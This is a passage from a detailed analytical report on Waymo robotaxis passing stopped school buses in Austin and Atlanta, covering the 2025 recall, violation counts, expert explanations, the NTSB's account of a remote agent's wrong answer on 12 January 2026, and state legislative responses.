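In early December 2025, as Waymo prepared its recall filing, Austin ISD offered the company buses and a parking lot for further tests of the software, the district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. District staff met every request from Waymo's team over about four hours.

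Hafezizadeh called the session a test, while Waymo described it to Fox 7 Austin as "a collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". Engineers run a test to check whether the existing software does the right thing, whereas they collect data from the car's sensors to improve a later version.

Hafezizadeh was disappointed that Waymo cars had "another two or three violations" after the session. If Waymo was only gathering recordings, the session could hardly have prevented violations later that month, though his complaint would be fair if it was a test. In mid-January the company was still reviewing the material. In February its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that Waymo was working what it had learned into its systems, according to CBS News.

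A photo caption in School Transportation News dates the session to December but gives no day. The district recorded three more violations that month and another on 12 January, so a session before 11 December would have been followed by four violations by the time the article appeared on 20 January. Hafezizadeh's remark therefore implies that either the session took place between 11 and 19 December or he spoke before the January violation.

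The defect in Waymo's recall filing concerned what a car did after it had begun to yield to a bus. Recordings of light patterns would help mainly with an earlier step, recognising that the bus is signalling. Waymo's interest in them suggests that, in the same month it reported the remedy complete, it thought recognition needed work. Waymo might collect such data routinely, however, so this doesn't prove that poor recognition caused the violations.

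Using buses from several manufacturers made sense because bus lights can differ in position, brightness and flashing pattern. A camera that takes separate frames will catch a flashing light dark in some of them, so the software has to combine several frames to tell a flashing light from one that is off. Austin's fleet is mixed. According to the NTSB, the buses in two January incidents were a 2025 Thomas Built and a 2023 International.

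A parking lot also suits data collection, because staff can hold a bus still and repeat the same signals while cars approach from chosen distances and angles. But it is a poor place to prove that the cars are safe, because it has no ordinary traffic to block their view of the bus, and testers would not put children at risk by having them cross in front of the cars.

Four hours is also too short to measure a rare failure. If each of the two cars approached a bus every two minutes, they would make 240 approaches in total. Even if they made no mistakes, the test would rule out only failure rates above about 1.25 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence (using the usual rule of three divided by the number of trials).

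The real failure rate was probably far lower than that. Koopman puts Waymo's Austin fleet at 200 cars. If each car met one stopped school bus per school day, which is a guess, the fleet would have had 1,000 encounters a week. The district's average of 1.5 violations a week would then be a failure rate of 0.15 per cent. Waymo would have needed about 2,000 approaches without a mistake to rule out a rate that high, which would have taken more than 33 hours at the same pace.

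### The violations of 11, 12 and 19 December

Three more Waymo cars passed Austin school buses between the November software fix and the winter break. The first did so on Thursday 11 December, the day after Waymo filed the recall.

Sources disagree about the date of the second violation. Fox 7 Austin lists the district's violations as 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall*, a machine-written summary of news reports, gives 12 December instead of the 13th. Friday the 12th is more likely, because school buses do not run their normal routes on Saturdays. The weekday is better evidence than the summary, which misdates the completion of the fix by more than three weeks. A bus taking children to a weekend event could still have recorded a violation on Saturday the 13th.

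The incident on Friday 19 December is the best documented of the three. Blad describes a video in which a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane while a child was preparing to cross the street to a waiting bus. The bus had its stop arm out. The duty to stop matters most in this situation because the child has to cross the car's lane.

Less is known about the incidents on 11 and 12 December. Particle.news reports that the cars in all three December videos passed buses whose stop arms were extended. In one video, which it does not date, the car slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed.

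That clip may be the one from 19 December. KXAN had found children visible in six of the first 19 Austin videos. By mid-January it had counted at least 22 videos, with children visible in seven, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026). If KXAN applied the same standard both times, it saw a child in only one of the added videos, so the clip with the adult and child and the clip with the child about to cross must be the same, unless KXAN's 22 left one of them out. Children may also have been present but out of the camera's view in other videos, for example while boarding from the kerb.

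The case of the car that slowed and carried on looks more like the defect in Waymo's filing than the 1 December case does, because the first event in that filing also involved a car that slowed without stopping. But the car might instead have failed to recognise the bus's signals, slowed for the two people in the road and continued once it had room. A recurrence of the defect would mean that the fix had not worked, whereas a failure to recognise the signals would point to a problem outside the recall.

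The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) reports another incident, on 19 January, in which a Waymo car drove through the opposite lane as children waited to cross to a bus with its stop arm out. The scene closely matches Blad's description of the 19 December video, and the January date is almost certainly a mistake:

- 19 January 2026 was Martin Luther King Jr. Day, a federal holiday on which schools normally close.
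- The district had already reached a total of 24 by 14 January, and The Verge gives the same total. A further violation on the 19th would have raised it.
- The NTSB names Austin incidents on 12 and 14 January but none on the 19th.

Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses* repeats the January date, but it summarises The Verge's article and so does not independently confirm the date.

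### The running count

Austin ISD's total number of reported violations rose from 19 to 24 in eight weeks. The figure of 19 comes from its lawyers' letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). The violation of 1 December brought the total to 20. The district reported 20 incidents to CBS News, while its police reported 20 citations in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

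| Date of the figure | Total | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | District's lawyers, in a letter to Waymo (Austin ISD) | Violations |
| Early December 2025 | 20 | The district, to CBS News | Incidents |
| Early December 2025 | 20 | District police, to Fox Business | Citations |
| 14 January 2026 | 24 | The district, to The Independent | Alleged violations |
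| Mid-January 2026 | At least 22 | KXAN, in The Independent | Videos |
| 29 January 2026 | 23 | The district, as reported by Blad | Incidents |
| 9 March 2026 | 25 | Assistant police chief Travis Pickford, to The Texas Tribune | Tickets |

The total of 24 matches the dated violations: 19 up to 14 November, one on 1 December, three later that month and one on 12 January. The total of 23 that Blad reported in late January would have been correct between 19 December and 12 January, so it is probably an old figure and not a correction. KXAN's count of 22 is a minimum, and the station may not have had every video.

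The numbers of violations and citations seem to have been close. Particle.news reports that Waymo had paid about $7,200 in fines, which is 24 tickets at $300 each.

Austin had five incidents between the software fix and 12 January, or six counting the 14 January incident that the NTSB lists. Fox 7 Austin wrote that the district had reported "dozens of violations, even after software updates", which could suggest that dozens came after the updates. The Verge counted at least four since the update, which fits the number after the December recall filing but omits the incident on 1 December.

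Those six incidents took place over about five and a half weeks of school, excluding Thanksgiving week and the winter break. That is about 1.1 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before the fix was complete. If the rate hadn't changed, there would still be more than a one-in-four chance of six or fewer incidents in a period that long. Waymo said in mid-January that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. The Austin record up to then is consistent with some improvement but can't confirm it.

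Pickford's total of 25 tickets in early March is only one more than the district's total on 14 January, and that day's incident probably accounts for the extra ticket. If so, Austin's cameras led to no new tickets for Waymo in about seven weeks of school. The next incident in the public record was on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

A gap that long is unlikely to be due to chance. If the risk had stayed constant from 18 November to early March, the chance that all six incidents would fall in the first five and a half of about twelve and a half school weeks is less than 1 per cent. Waymo was also expanding its service area in Austin in January, so its cars should have encountered more buses.

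The main doubt is whether the March figure was complete. Reviewing footage takes time, so an incident from late February might not have been counted yet. One or two missing incidents would make the gap less striking.

A falling count in February is poor evidence that the recall remedy worked. If the improvement was real, it came two months after the November fix, and something else probably caused it. Peña told the Senate in February that Waymo had already made many software changes to "dramatically improve" its performance, though he did not list them in his answer. Waymo could also have changed its remote assistance or sent its cars along routes with fewer buses.

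### Outside explanations

Waymo has not published a cause for any of the December violations. In November 2026, according to Reuters, NHTSA was still trying to determine what caused the later incidents. The explanations that follow are the opinions of people outside the company.

Hafezizadeh's explanation is the simplest. He told School Transportation News that the cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, and that some do not stop at all. At a stop sign, a driver stops, checks that the way is clear and goes. A car that applied this rule to a bus would pause and then drive past, as several cars did in the autumn videos.

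This explanation fits the cars that paused, but so does Waymo's, that the software treated the car as being in the way. Neither accounts for the cars that never stopped. The prediction and planning records that NHTSA requested could distinguish between the two explanations.

Missy Cummings, who directs the Mason Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, suspects that a change in the software's architecture contributed to the incidents. Older automated driving systems detect objects in one module, classify them in another, and then apply explicit safety rules that limit what the car may do. Cummings told The Verge that Waymo was shifting from this approach towards end-to-end learning, in which a single model learns from large amounts of human driving, and that the school bus incidents showed "all the hallmarks of problems when you change architecture".

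Her theory would explain why the cars got worse at something they had handled before, and why one update did not fix it. A model that learns from human drivers might also learn some of their bad habits. But any large software change can break an old ability, so the timing does not show that end-to-end learning was the cause. Waymo says it uses a mix of the two approaches.

Waymo's description of the fix is some evidence against a purely end-to-end system, because the new priority for staying stopped looks like an explicit rule that overrides another part of the software. In the 12 January incident, the car sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had active signals, which suggests that the software handled recognition separately. A mixed system could still include learned parts that fail in the way Cummings describes.

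Koopman, who also suspects end-to-end learning, is more concerned with how hard such a system is to repair. He had predicted that it would do better in ordinary driving but prove "unruly" when engineers tried to correct rare cases. Engineers can often add a rule for one situation to a system with separate modules, but a single trained model has to be retrained with added examples and then checked to make sure it has not become worse at something else.

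He thinks Waymo's effort to create more training data for school buses supports this view. But the parking-lot session is weak evidence for it, because a separate module that detects flashing lights also learns from examples. Engineers would want the same recordings for a modular system.

The Verge also raises the possibility that Waymo's stated aim of making its cars more "confidently assertive" may have made them less likely to wait. The defect in the recall filing was roughly similar, as the car moved to avoid holding up others. But nobody has linked a particular December violation to a change in assertiveness.

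Wendy Ju, who studies human-robot interaction at Cornell Tech, places more emphasis on how hard the task is. Children behave unpredictably around buses, and she argues that drivers have to use judgement as well as rules. Koopman regards passing a loading bus as one of the most clear-cut violations. His argument is stronger for a car that has recognised the signals, because the law then requires it only to stay where it is. Ju's point applies better while the car is approaching, when other vehicles may hide the bus or its lights may be hard to see.

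### Ways to avoid the buses

Koopman argues that Waymo did not need to know the cause to reduce the risk. Every automated driving system has an operational design domain, the set of places and conditions in which its maker intends it to work. He wanted Waymo to place stopped school buses outside that domain until it could show school districts that it had solved the problem. The cars would have to avoid these buses as far as possible and shut down safely if they met one.

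He suggested several ways of doing this. Waymo could keep its cars away from school bus stops at the scheduled times, which school districts publish, or it could track the buses. Austin ISD has apparently had an app for tracking them since 2016. Waymo could also put safety drivers in cars that operate near buses, or have its cars treat every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off, regardless of its lights.

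The last idea would work even if the cars could not read the lights reliably. However, a car might wait indefinitely behind an empty parked bus, and somebody would have to decide when it could go. The idea would also not help if a car failed to recognise the vehicle as a school bus.

On 14 January Austin ISD again asked Waymo to stop operating in the mornings and afternoons when students were using its buses, and said it was still exploring legal action. Cummings thought the company should have agreed, because it would lose only about 45 minutes in the morning and 45 in the afternoon. But the pause the district had demanded in November totaled eight hours and ten minutes a day and included both rush hours. A pause limited to the times and streets of bus stops would have disrupted Waymo's service far less, but the company would have needed the district's route data to plan it.

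## The remote assistance error of January 2026 and the NTSB investigation

On 14 January 2026, when Austin ISD repeated its request for a pause, the latest violation it knew of had happened on 12 January. That violation is now the best documented of the Austin incidents because the NTSB reconstructed it in a preliminary report published on 3 March. The Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a remote agent a question about the bus's signals. The agent gave the wrong answer, and the car drove on.

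### East Oltorf Street, 7:55 a.m.

The westbound bus had stopped in the right-hand lane of the 1700 block of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and both stop arms were extended on the driver's side, facing the eastbound lanes. The Waymo car, an empty 2024 Jaguar I-Pace, was approaching in the left of the two eastbound through-lanes, with a left-turn lane and one westbound lane between it and the bus. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

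The NTSB used video to work out what happened next:

1. The Waymo car stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The stopped Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another passenger vehicle passed the bus in the right eastbound lane.
5. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
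6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and a passenger vehicle behind it did the same.

Six vehicles passed the stopped bus, and there was no crash. Four had already gone by when the remote agent gave the waiting Waymo car the wrong answer. The Waymo car then passed the bus, and the vehicle behind it followed. A robotaxi that waits for a bus can hold back the drivers behind it, so the agent's error may have caused two illegal passes.

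The NTSB does not give a time for each step, and news reports describe the sequence differently. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, wrote that the passing vehicles "prompted" the car's question. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) also places the question after several vehicles had passed. The NTSB wrote that the car sent the question "once stopped", which could mean before, during or after those passes. If the passing traffic did trigger the question, the software may have treated other drivers' offences as a sign that the bus was not signalling, though the preliminary report neither supports nor excludes this.

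### Why the November fix did not prevent it

The remedy Waymo filed keeps a car waiting for a school bus even if the software calculates that the car is in another vehicle's way. But it applies only while the software registers the bus's signals as active, and the agent had just reported that they were not. The car would therefore have driven on even if the remedy worked as designed.

The incident is therefore weak evidence that the defect behind the recall remained, but it shows that removing the defect was not enough to keep an updated car from passing a stopped school bus.

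Some of the cars that stopped for school buses in the autumn but set off too early may also have been acting on a remote agent's answer. Waymo could check this because it logs every interaction between its agents and its cars. Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations, described this logging in a letter of 17 February 2026 to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts who was investigating remote assistance at seven companies.

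Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their cars used remote assistance, and for details of any crash or near miss to which it had contributed. Waymo declined to answer either question, saying the information was confidential. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Markey's office, states that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervened. The public therefore can't tell whether wrong answers like the one on East Oltorf Street were rare or caused many of the Austin violations.

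It is also unclear when Waymo introduced this question about school buses. If it was one of the unnamed enhancements in the November update, the update removed one way for a car to pass a bus but added another. If the question is older, agents' mistakes could also have contributed to violations before the fix.

### Why the car needed to ask

McNamara wrote that a car asks for help in ambiguous situations "even if the ADS can confidently proceed", as an extra safeguard, and that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before an agent replies. The question therefore does not prove that the software failed to recognise the signals.

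The automated driving system (ADS) may have already concluded that the signals were probably active, in which case the remote agent's answer overrode a correct judgement and made the car less safe. Or the ADS may have been unable to tell whether they were active, even though the bus had strobing lights and two extended stop arms in clear daylight. That would suggest a weakness in recognition that Waymo would need to correct even if its agents never made a mistake. The car's records of what it detected, and with what confidence, should show which happened.

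The car was facing east about half an hour after sunrise, so the sun was low and roughly ahead of it and may have caused glare. The three westbound vehicles also drove between the car and the bus, and could have briefly hidden the stop arms. The NTSB does not mention glare or a blocked view.

In March, Waymo told KXAN that it was working with the district on further tests of stop-arm lighting patterns, according to School Bus Fleet. Waymo did not say whether poor recognition of the signals had played a part in this incident.

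The agent's mistake is just as hard to explain. The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could mean that either was false. The NTSB has not published what images the agent saw or for how long. A single frame could have shown the lights between flashes, but an extended stop arm would be visible in every frame unless something blocked it.

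Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence, and whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. Neither is a likely explanation for the error. Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold local licences, but this agent was in Michigan and was answering a question about what was visible, not about Texas law. Waymo puts the median one-way delay between a car and its US centres at about 150 milliseconds. The stop arms were still out when the car left, so a slightly old picture should have shown them too.

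Time pressure is a more plausible explanation. McNamara wrote that Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and an interaction typically lasts seconds. An agent expected to answer quickly may not watch long enough to see a light flash or a passing vehicle move out of the way. But this is only a possibility, and the NTSB has not reported how long the agent took.

### Whether the car could have checked the answer

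Interiano (2026), writing for the driverless truck company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explained to Markey that under an industry best practice, the ADS alone determines how to carry out a remote agent's suggestions safely. Waymo similarly says in *Advice, not control* (2026), a blog post from the same day as McNamara's letter, that its ADS can use or reject an agent's advice.

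Markey's office argues that the East Oltorf Street incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and asks why this car followed it. The criticism is fair, but Waymo's promise was narrower than the senator's summary. McNamara wrote that the ADS "can" reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe *paths*. He gave the example of a car that waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter that route.

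A car can check a proposed path against its own sensors, but an answer about a bus's signals is harder to check, since the software may have requested help because its sensor data was inconclusive. McNamara also wrote that the ADS responds appropriately if the scene changes after an agent gives advice, but that would not have helped here because the agent's answer was wrong from the start.

After the agent's mistaken answer, the car could have stopped again if its software had recognised the two stop arms, which stayed out as it drew closer. Waymo has not said whether the software continues to check for a bus's signals after an agent has answered "No", or how much evidence is required for it to override the agent's answer.

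Waymo could also have a second agent confirm every "No", because a wrong "No" can send a car past children, while a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait unnecessarily. If each agent were wrong once in 1,000 answers and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only once in a million. The real improvement would be smaller, because a poor camera view could mislead both.

"Advice, not control" is accurate in that the agent did not steer the car or press its accelerator. But whether the car moved at all seems to have depended on the agent's advice, and that matters more for the safety of a child near the bus than who planned the car's path.

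### Training, audits and the lack of an announced change

About 70 remote agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. They do not watch the cars continuously. Each request goes to an available agent with the right certification, who returns to a common pool after handling it.

McNamara wrote that agents must pass a test for each type of request and recertify every six months. Waymo also imposes "instant decertification for mistakes" and requires remedial training before an agent returns to live work. If the company followed this policy, the agent in Novi lost certification at least temporarily. Decertification and retraining may stop that agent from repeating the error, but they would not make the question clearer, improve the images or change how much weight the software gives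 the answer.

In 2025 the standards and certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance. The auditors examined training and daily operations during a visit of several days and confirmed that the programme followed industry best practice. McNamara gives no figure for how often agents answer correctly and mentions no error rate in his account of the audit. A properly trained agent working within the definition of remote assistance could still misread a bus's lights.

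McNamara's letter and the blog post both appeared five weeks after the 12 January incident, but neither mentions it or announces any change to remote assistance in response. After the NTSB published its preliminary report, Waymo told KXAN that it appreciated the agency's work and would remain "a committed and collaborative party" to the investigation. NTSB rules limit what a party may disclose about an open investigation, which may partly explain why Waymo has not said more. Waymo may have changed its procedures without announcing it.

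On 31 March Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). His office said no federal standards govern these operations, so each company decides how to train its agents and which questions its cars may send them.

### What the NTSB is investigating

The NTSB opened its investigation, HWY26FH007, on 23 January, before the public knew that a remote agent had been involved in any of the Austin incidents. The agency said it would examine "the interaction between Waymo vehicles and school buses" that had stopped for students, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, called the investigation an opportunity to give the NTSB "transparent insights" into the company's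 approach to safety.

On the same day, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB is investigating that collision separately. Both cases involve a remote agent in Novi. According to the NTSB, the agent in the Santa Monica case called 911 after the collision and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. The NTSB's account of that collision does not mention a school bus.

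The Austin investigation covers all aspects of the 12 January incident and similar incidents involving Austin ISD buses. Waymo and the district are the only listed parties. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* noted that Waymo cars had passed school buses in at least two states but that the investigation focuses on Austin. The investigation's findings may therefore not explain the incidents in Atlanta.

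The NTSB labels its account preliminary and has not yet determined a probable cause, so School Bus Fleet's headline that the agency "determines human error" led to the illegal pass goes too far. The NTSB reported that the remote assistance agent answered "No" and that the car then drove on, which makes the answer an obvious candidate for the cause. The probable cause could also include the design of the question or the way the software used the reply.

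The NTSB's investigation may extend beyond the remote agent's mistake. In 2018, a test vehicle with an automated driving system still in development and a safety driver on board hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB examined the system's limitations and the company's testing procedures, oversight of the safety driver and safety culture, according to its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026). A similar approach in Austin would cover how Waymo trains and supervises its agents, and why it lets one agent's answer decide whether a car can pass a school bus.

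### The incidents of 14 January and 25 March

The NTSB's preliminary report also mentions that a Waymo car passed a 2023 International school bus on a special-needs route on 14 January, two days after the East Oltorf Street incident. Children on such routes can take longer to board, for example if they use a wheelchair lift, so drivers may have to wait longer than usual. The NTSB gives no street, time or sequence of events, and does not say whether the car stopped or contacted a remote agent.

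Ten weeks later, on Wednesday 25 March, another Waymo car passed a stopped Austin ISD bus. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that children were boarding and that the NTSB confirmed it would add the incident to its existing investigation. News Radio KLBJ's *NTSB Looking Into Another Report of Waymo Taxi Illegally Passing AISD Bus* also reports that the NTSB added the incident, which the district had reported. Neither station gives a location, time of day or cause.

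Talk1370 wrongly reports that the NTSB began its investigation the previous year, probably confusing it with NHTSA's. But the two stations agree on the date of the incident and the NTSB's involvement. The incident happened more than four months after Waymo finished installing the November update, so the violations continued after January. Because the cause is unknown, it is unclear whether the car repeated the recalled defect, failed to recognise the bus or followed another wrong answer from remote assistance. Waymo said only that it would continue to work with the district and the NTSB.

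The NTSB still listed the Austin case as ongoing on 20 April. In November, Bot Mutiny cited Reuters as reporting that the agency was still investigating the school bus incidents. The preliminary report of 3 March is the latest known account of the NTSB's findings. When the investigation opened, School Bus Fleet reported that a more detailed report was expected in one to two years, or between January 2027 and January 2028.

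## Reports from Atlanta and other cities

Atlanta Public Schools is the only district outside Austin known to have reported Waymo cars passing its stopped buses. Its count rose from six in December 2025 to nine by late January 2026. The district has not published dates for the three added cases, so it is unclear whether they happened after 17 November, when Waymo finished installing the fix.

### From six violations to nine

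The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the district's first six cases ran from May to 11 November 2025. All six happened before the fix was complete, but the last happened during the rollout, and outsiders can't tell whether that car already had the new software.

The only other case with an exact date is the 22 September incident that prompted the federal investigation. If the district's first case was in May, it came before Waymo joined the Uber app in Atlanta in late June.

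The Atlanta Journal-Constitution dated the latest of the six cases to 11 November, in an article published after NHTSA had acknowledged Waymo's recall filing. Spotlight South Cobb News' *NHTSA Investigating Waymo After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses in Atlanta*, published before Waymo filed the recall, places the cases "between May and December". December is probably when the district gave out the figure, not when one of the cases happened.

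Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* makes another mistake about the order of events by saying that NHTSA began investigating after the district reported six cases. The investigation began more than three weeks before the sixth case happened.

On 29 January 2026 Blad reported the new total of nine violations since May 2025, citing district spokesperson Seth Coleman. Austin's spokesperson told her that violations there had continued after the recall, but she reports no such statement from Atlanta.

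The three added cases may be new passes from December and January. By mid-December the district had been watching for Waymo cars for weeks, so it had probably found most of the earlier passes. But it may have found more on old footage, as Austin did in the autumn, or police may have taken weeks to confirm some clips.

If all three were new, Atlanta's rate went up after the fix. The first six cases came over roughly 18 weeks of school, and these three would have come in about five, between mid-December and late January. With so few cases, the increase could be chance, but it is also a reason to suspect that at least one of the three was an older case found late.

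Every documented incident since the fix has so far come from Austin, so the dates of the Atlanta reports matter. A single Atlanta case from after 17 November would show that updated cars were passing stopped school buses in a second city, with different streets and a different school bus fleet.

No later count from Atlanta is public. According to Bot Mutiny, Reuters still gave the figure of six in November 2026. In October 2026, *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026) also mentioned the bus incidents, but linked to an article from December 2025. Repeating old figures doesn't show that the passes stopped.

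### The district's request and its advice to drivers

Blad reports that Atlanta Public Schools, like Austin ISD, asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo's answer to Atlanta is not public, but the company did not cut back its service in Austin or elsewhere, according to School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026). Waymo briefly suspended service in San Francisco in December, after a power outage left its cars stopped in the road. A pause around school hours would have cost more, because Waymo would have had to repeat it every school day.

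The district also told its bus drivers to make sure Waymo cars had stopped completely before opening the bus doors, according to the television station 11Alive, whose report Axios repeated in *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times*. By January, Coleman was describing the advice more generally, as using extra caution when a Waymo car is near a scheduled stop.

The advice to wait for the car to stop before opening the bus doors protects children from a car that never stops, but does little if the car stops and then drives on. In some of the first six Atlanta videos, the car slowed or briefly stopped and then continued. A bus driver who opened the doors as soon as such a car stopped could have let children out just before it moved again. The advice would not have helped on 22 September either, because children were already getting off when the car arrived.

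### Notices by post, but no roadside tickets

Atlanta police told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that they had mailed Waymo six notices of violation. The fine is $1,000, compared with $300 in Austin. The police review all school bus violations, so the six notices probably match the district's first six cases.

An officer who sees a Waymo car pass a stopped school bus can't write an ordinary ticket, because the city's courts cannot process traffic citations for autonomous vehicles. Under a police policy in force since May 2025, the officer writes a report instead. The report carries no fine, but a pass recorded on camera can cost Waymo $1,000. Spotlight South Cobb News concluded from the ticketing problem that enforcement might fall to federal regulators, but this overlooks the notices sent by post.

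Georgia law lets an automated driving system operate without a human driver but does not say who then counts as the driver. Drew Ashby, a lawyer near Atlanta who represents people injured in crashes, argues that Waymo does and that it could face a misdemeanour charge. He doubts that prosecutors would want to take on such a complicated case, or that a $1,000 fine would matter much to the company.

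### Rick Williams and the Georgia legislature

The strongest political response came from Rick Williams, a Republican state senator. He had co-written Addy's Law, which raised Georgia's penalties for illegally passing a school bus and takes its name from an eight-year-old whom a driver killed beside one. He wanted Waymo's whole programme paused until the company could guarantee how its cars would behave around buses, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Should Waymo be held to a higher standard than human drivers?*

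In December 2025 he was also drafting a bill to strengthen oversight of autonomous vehicles, according to 41NBC's *Georgia leaders call for action after self-driving Waymo cars caught illegally passing*. He called for a "complete stoppage" because school buses are on the road from 5:30 a.m. to 7 p.m. Robb Pitts, the Fulton County commission chair and a longtime promoter of driverless cars, suggested a temporary pause only at pick-up and drop-off times. The county has no power over Waymo or Atlanta's streets, so neither man could impose his proposal.

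There is no sign that Williams's bill became law. The Georgia General Assembly (2026) published a list of Senate bills with short captions on 27 March. No caption for bills 300 to 599, which cover January and most of February 2026, mentions autonomous vehicles. The measures listed first under his name in LegiPlex's *Rick Williams* concern other subjects, such as cemeteries and veterans' licence plates. He may have used a vague caption or introduced a bill later, but a late bill had little time to pass because the session was due to end on 2 April, according to WABE's *2026 Gold Dome Bill Tracker* (2026).

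In the state House, Representative Clint Crowe and others introduced a more modest measure in February. Georgia General Assembly's *House Resolution 1371* (2026) proposed a study committee on the grounds that most of the state's vehicle law assumes a human driver. The committee's seven members would have reviewed traffic law, safety rules and liability and recommended changes by 1 December 2026, according to BillTrack50's *HR1371* (2026).

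A House committee endorsed a revised version of the resolution on 19 March. It was 180th on the next day's House calendar, and FastDemocracy's *HR 1371* (2026) records no vote on it. It apparently lapsed when the session ended. Even if the House had adopted it, changing the law would have required another bill.

### Other cities where Waymo operates

No Waymo pass of a stopped school bus is publicly known from any other city. The evidence behind that statement varies a lot from place to place:

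| Place | Known passes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 25 tickets by 9 March 2026, and another incident on 25 March | Cameras on the district's buses, police review |
| Atlanta | 9 by 29 January 2026 | District's count, cameras on buses, police notices |
| DeKalb County, next to Atlanta | None | District said in December 2025 that it had received no similar reports |
| Los Angeles | None | Los Angeles Unified said in January 2026 that it had no documented incidents |
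| Phoenix, San Francisco Bay Area, Miami | None | No known statement from a school district |
| Dallas, Houston, San Antonio | None | No known statement; service still only planned in January 2026 |

School Bus Fleet, Axios and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution describe cases only from Austin and Atlanta, though their wording suggests the problem was more widespread. School Bus Fleet wrote of failures "in multiple cities", and the other two mentioned similar incidents in "other states".

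Waymo's critics did not name another city either. Witherite Law Group, a firm that campaigns on the issue, listed failures from around the country for School Bus Fleet. The list included a car that drove into a police stop in Los Angeles and collisions in San Francisco and Phoenix, but no school bus incidents in those cities. The Teamsters union in California wanted the state to suspend Waymo's licence and cited the school bus violations, but did not name a case in California. Both had good reason to mention a case in another city if they knew of one, so probably none was public at the time, though some may have happened.

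Waymo's Atlanta service area extends into DeKalb County, so the same fleet operates under the same state law in both school districts. Atlanta's district has nine known cases, while DeKalb's said it had received no reports. The difference may partly reflect coverage, since Waymo serves only part of DeKalb and its cars would meet fewer of that district's buses. DeKalb's district also did not say that it had searched its footage for violations.

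Dallas, Houston and San Antonio could provide a clearer test of the fix. Waymo had not yet started carrying passengers there in late January 2026, so if one of its robotaxis in service there passed a stopped school bus, it would have happened after the fix. The same Texas law on stopping for school buses applies in these cities as in Austin. But Austin's mailed tickets seem to depend partly on a city ordinance, and a Texas city without one might have no similar system for recording violations.

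### Why the known cases come from two cities

The Austin and Atlanta districts have stop-arm cameras, but many others do not. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution wrote that many districts in the Atlanta region lack them, so there could well be more cases there that no camera recorded. Austin has cameras on every bus. The share of Atlanta's buses with cameras is not public, so the district's nine cases may also be an undercount.

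However, a district could have full camera coverage and still not know that it had a case. Austin ISD found its cases only after the Atlanta incident prompted it to look. Georgia's highway safety office estimates that drivers in the state illegally pass school buses about 9,000 times a day. Among that many, a few Waymo cars are easy to miss unless somebody searches for them.

In both cities, police also send the penalty to the vehicle's owner, so officials can count the penalties recorded in Waymo's name. Whether the law clearly defines who is driving seems to matter less. Arizona's law is clearer than Georgia's because it treats the automated driving system as the driver for traffic purposes, but no case is known from Phoenix.

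Much of the other evidence came from local journalists. 11Alive and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution obtained the Atlanta videos, and KXAN obtained Austin's. Once a city has one known case, reporters ask about others, but they may never ask districts elsewhere. Even Atlanta's district had not replied to School Transportation News when the publication wrote about the violations in January.

Mileage does not explain the pattern. According to Turnbull, Waymo's cars drove over 271 million miles without a human driver between September 2020 and June 2026, and only 8.6 million of those, about 3 per cent, were in Atlanta. The older miles are less relevant because the fleet ran earlier software then. But even if every Atlanta mile came after July 2025, when the fleet passed 100 million miles, the city would account for only about 5 per cent of the miles driven since.

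Nine passes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta is about one per million miles. If Waymo's cars had passed buses at that rate everywhere since July 2025, there would have been about 170 cases outside Atlanta, and Austin accounts for fewer than 30 of those. The difference is not a realistic estimate of the number of unreported passes, because Atlanta's rate may have been unusually high and the cars may have improved during 2026. But many passes could have gone unreported even if Atlanta's rate was typical.

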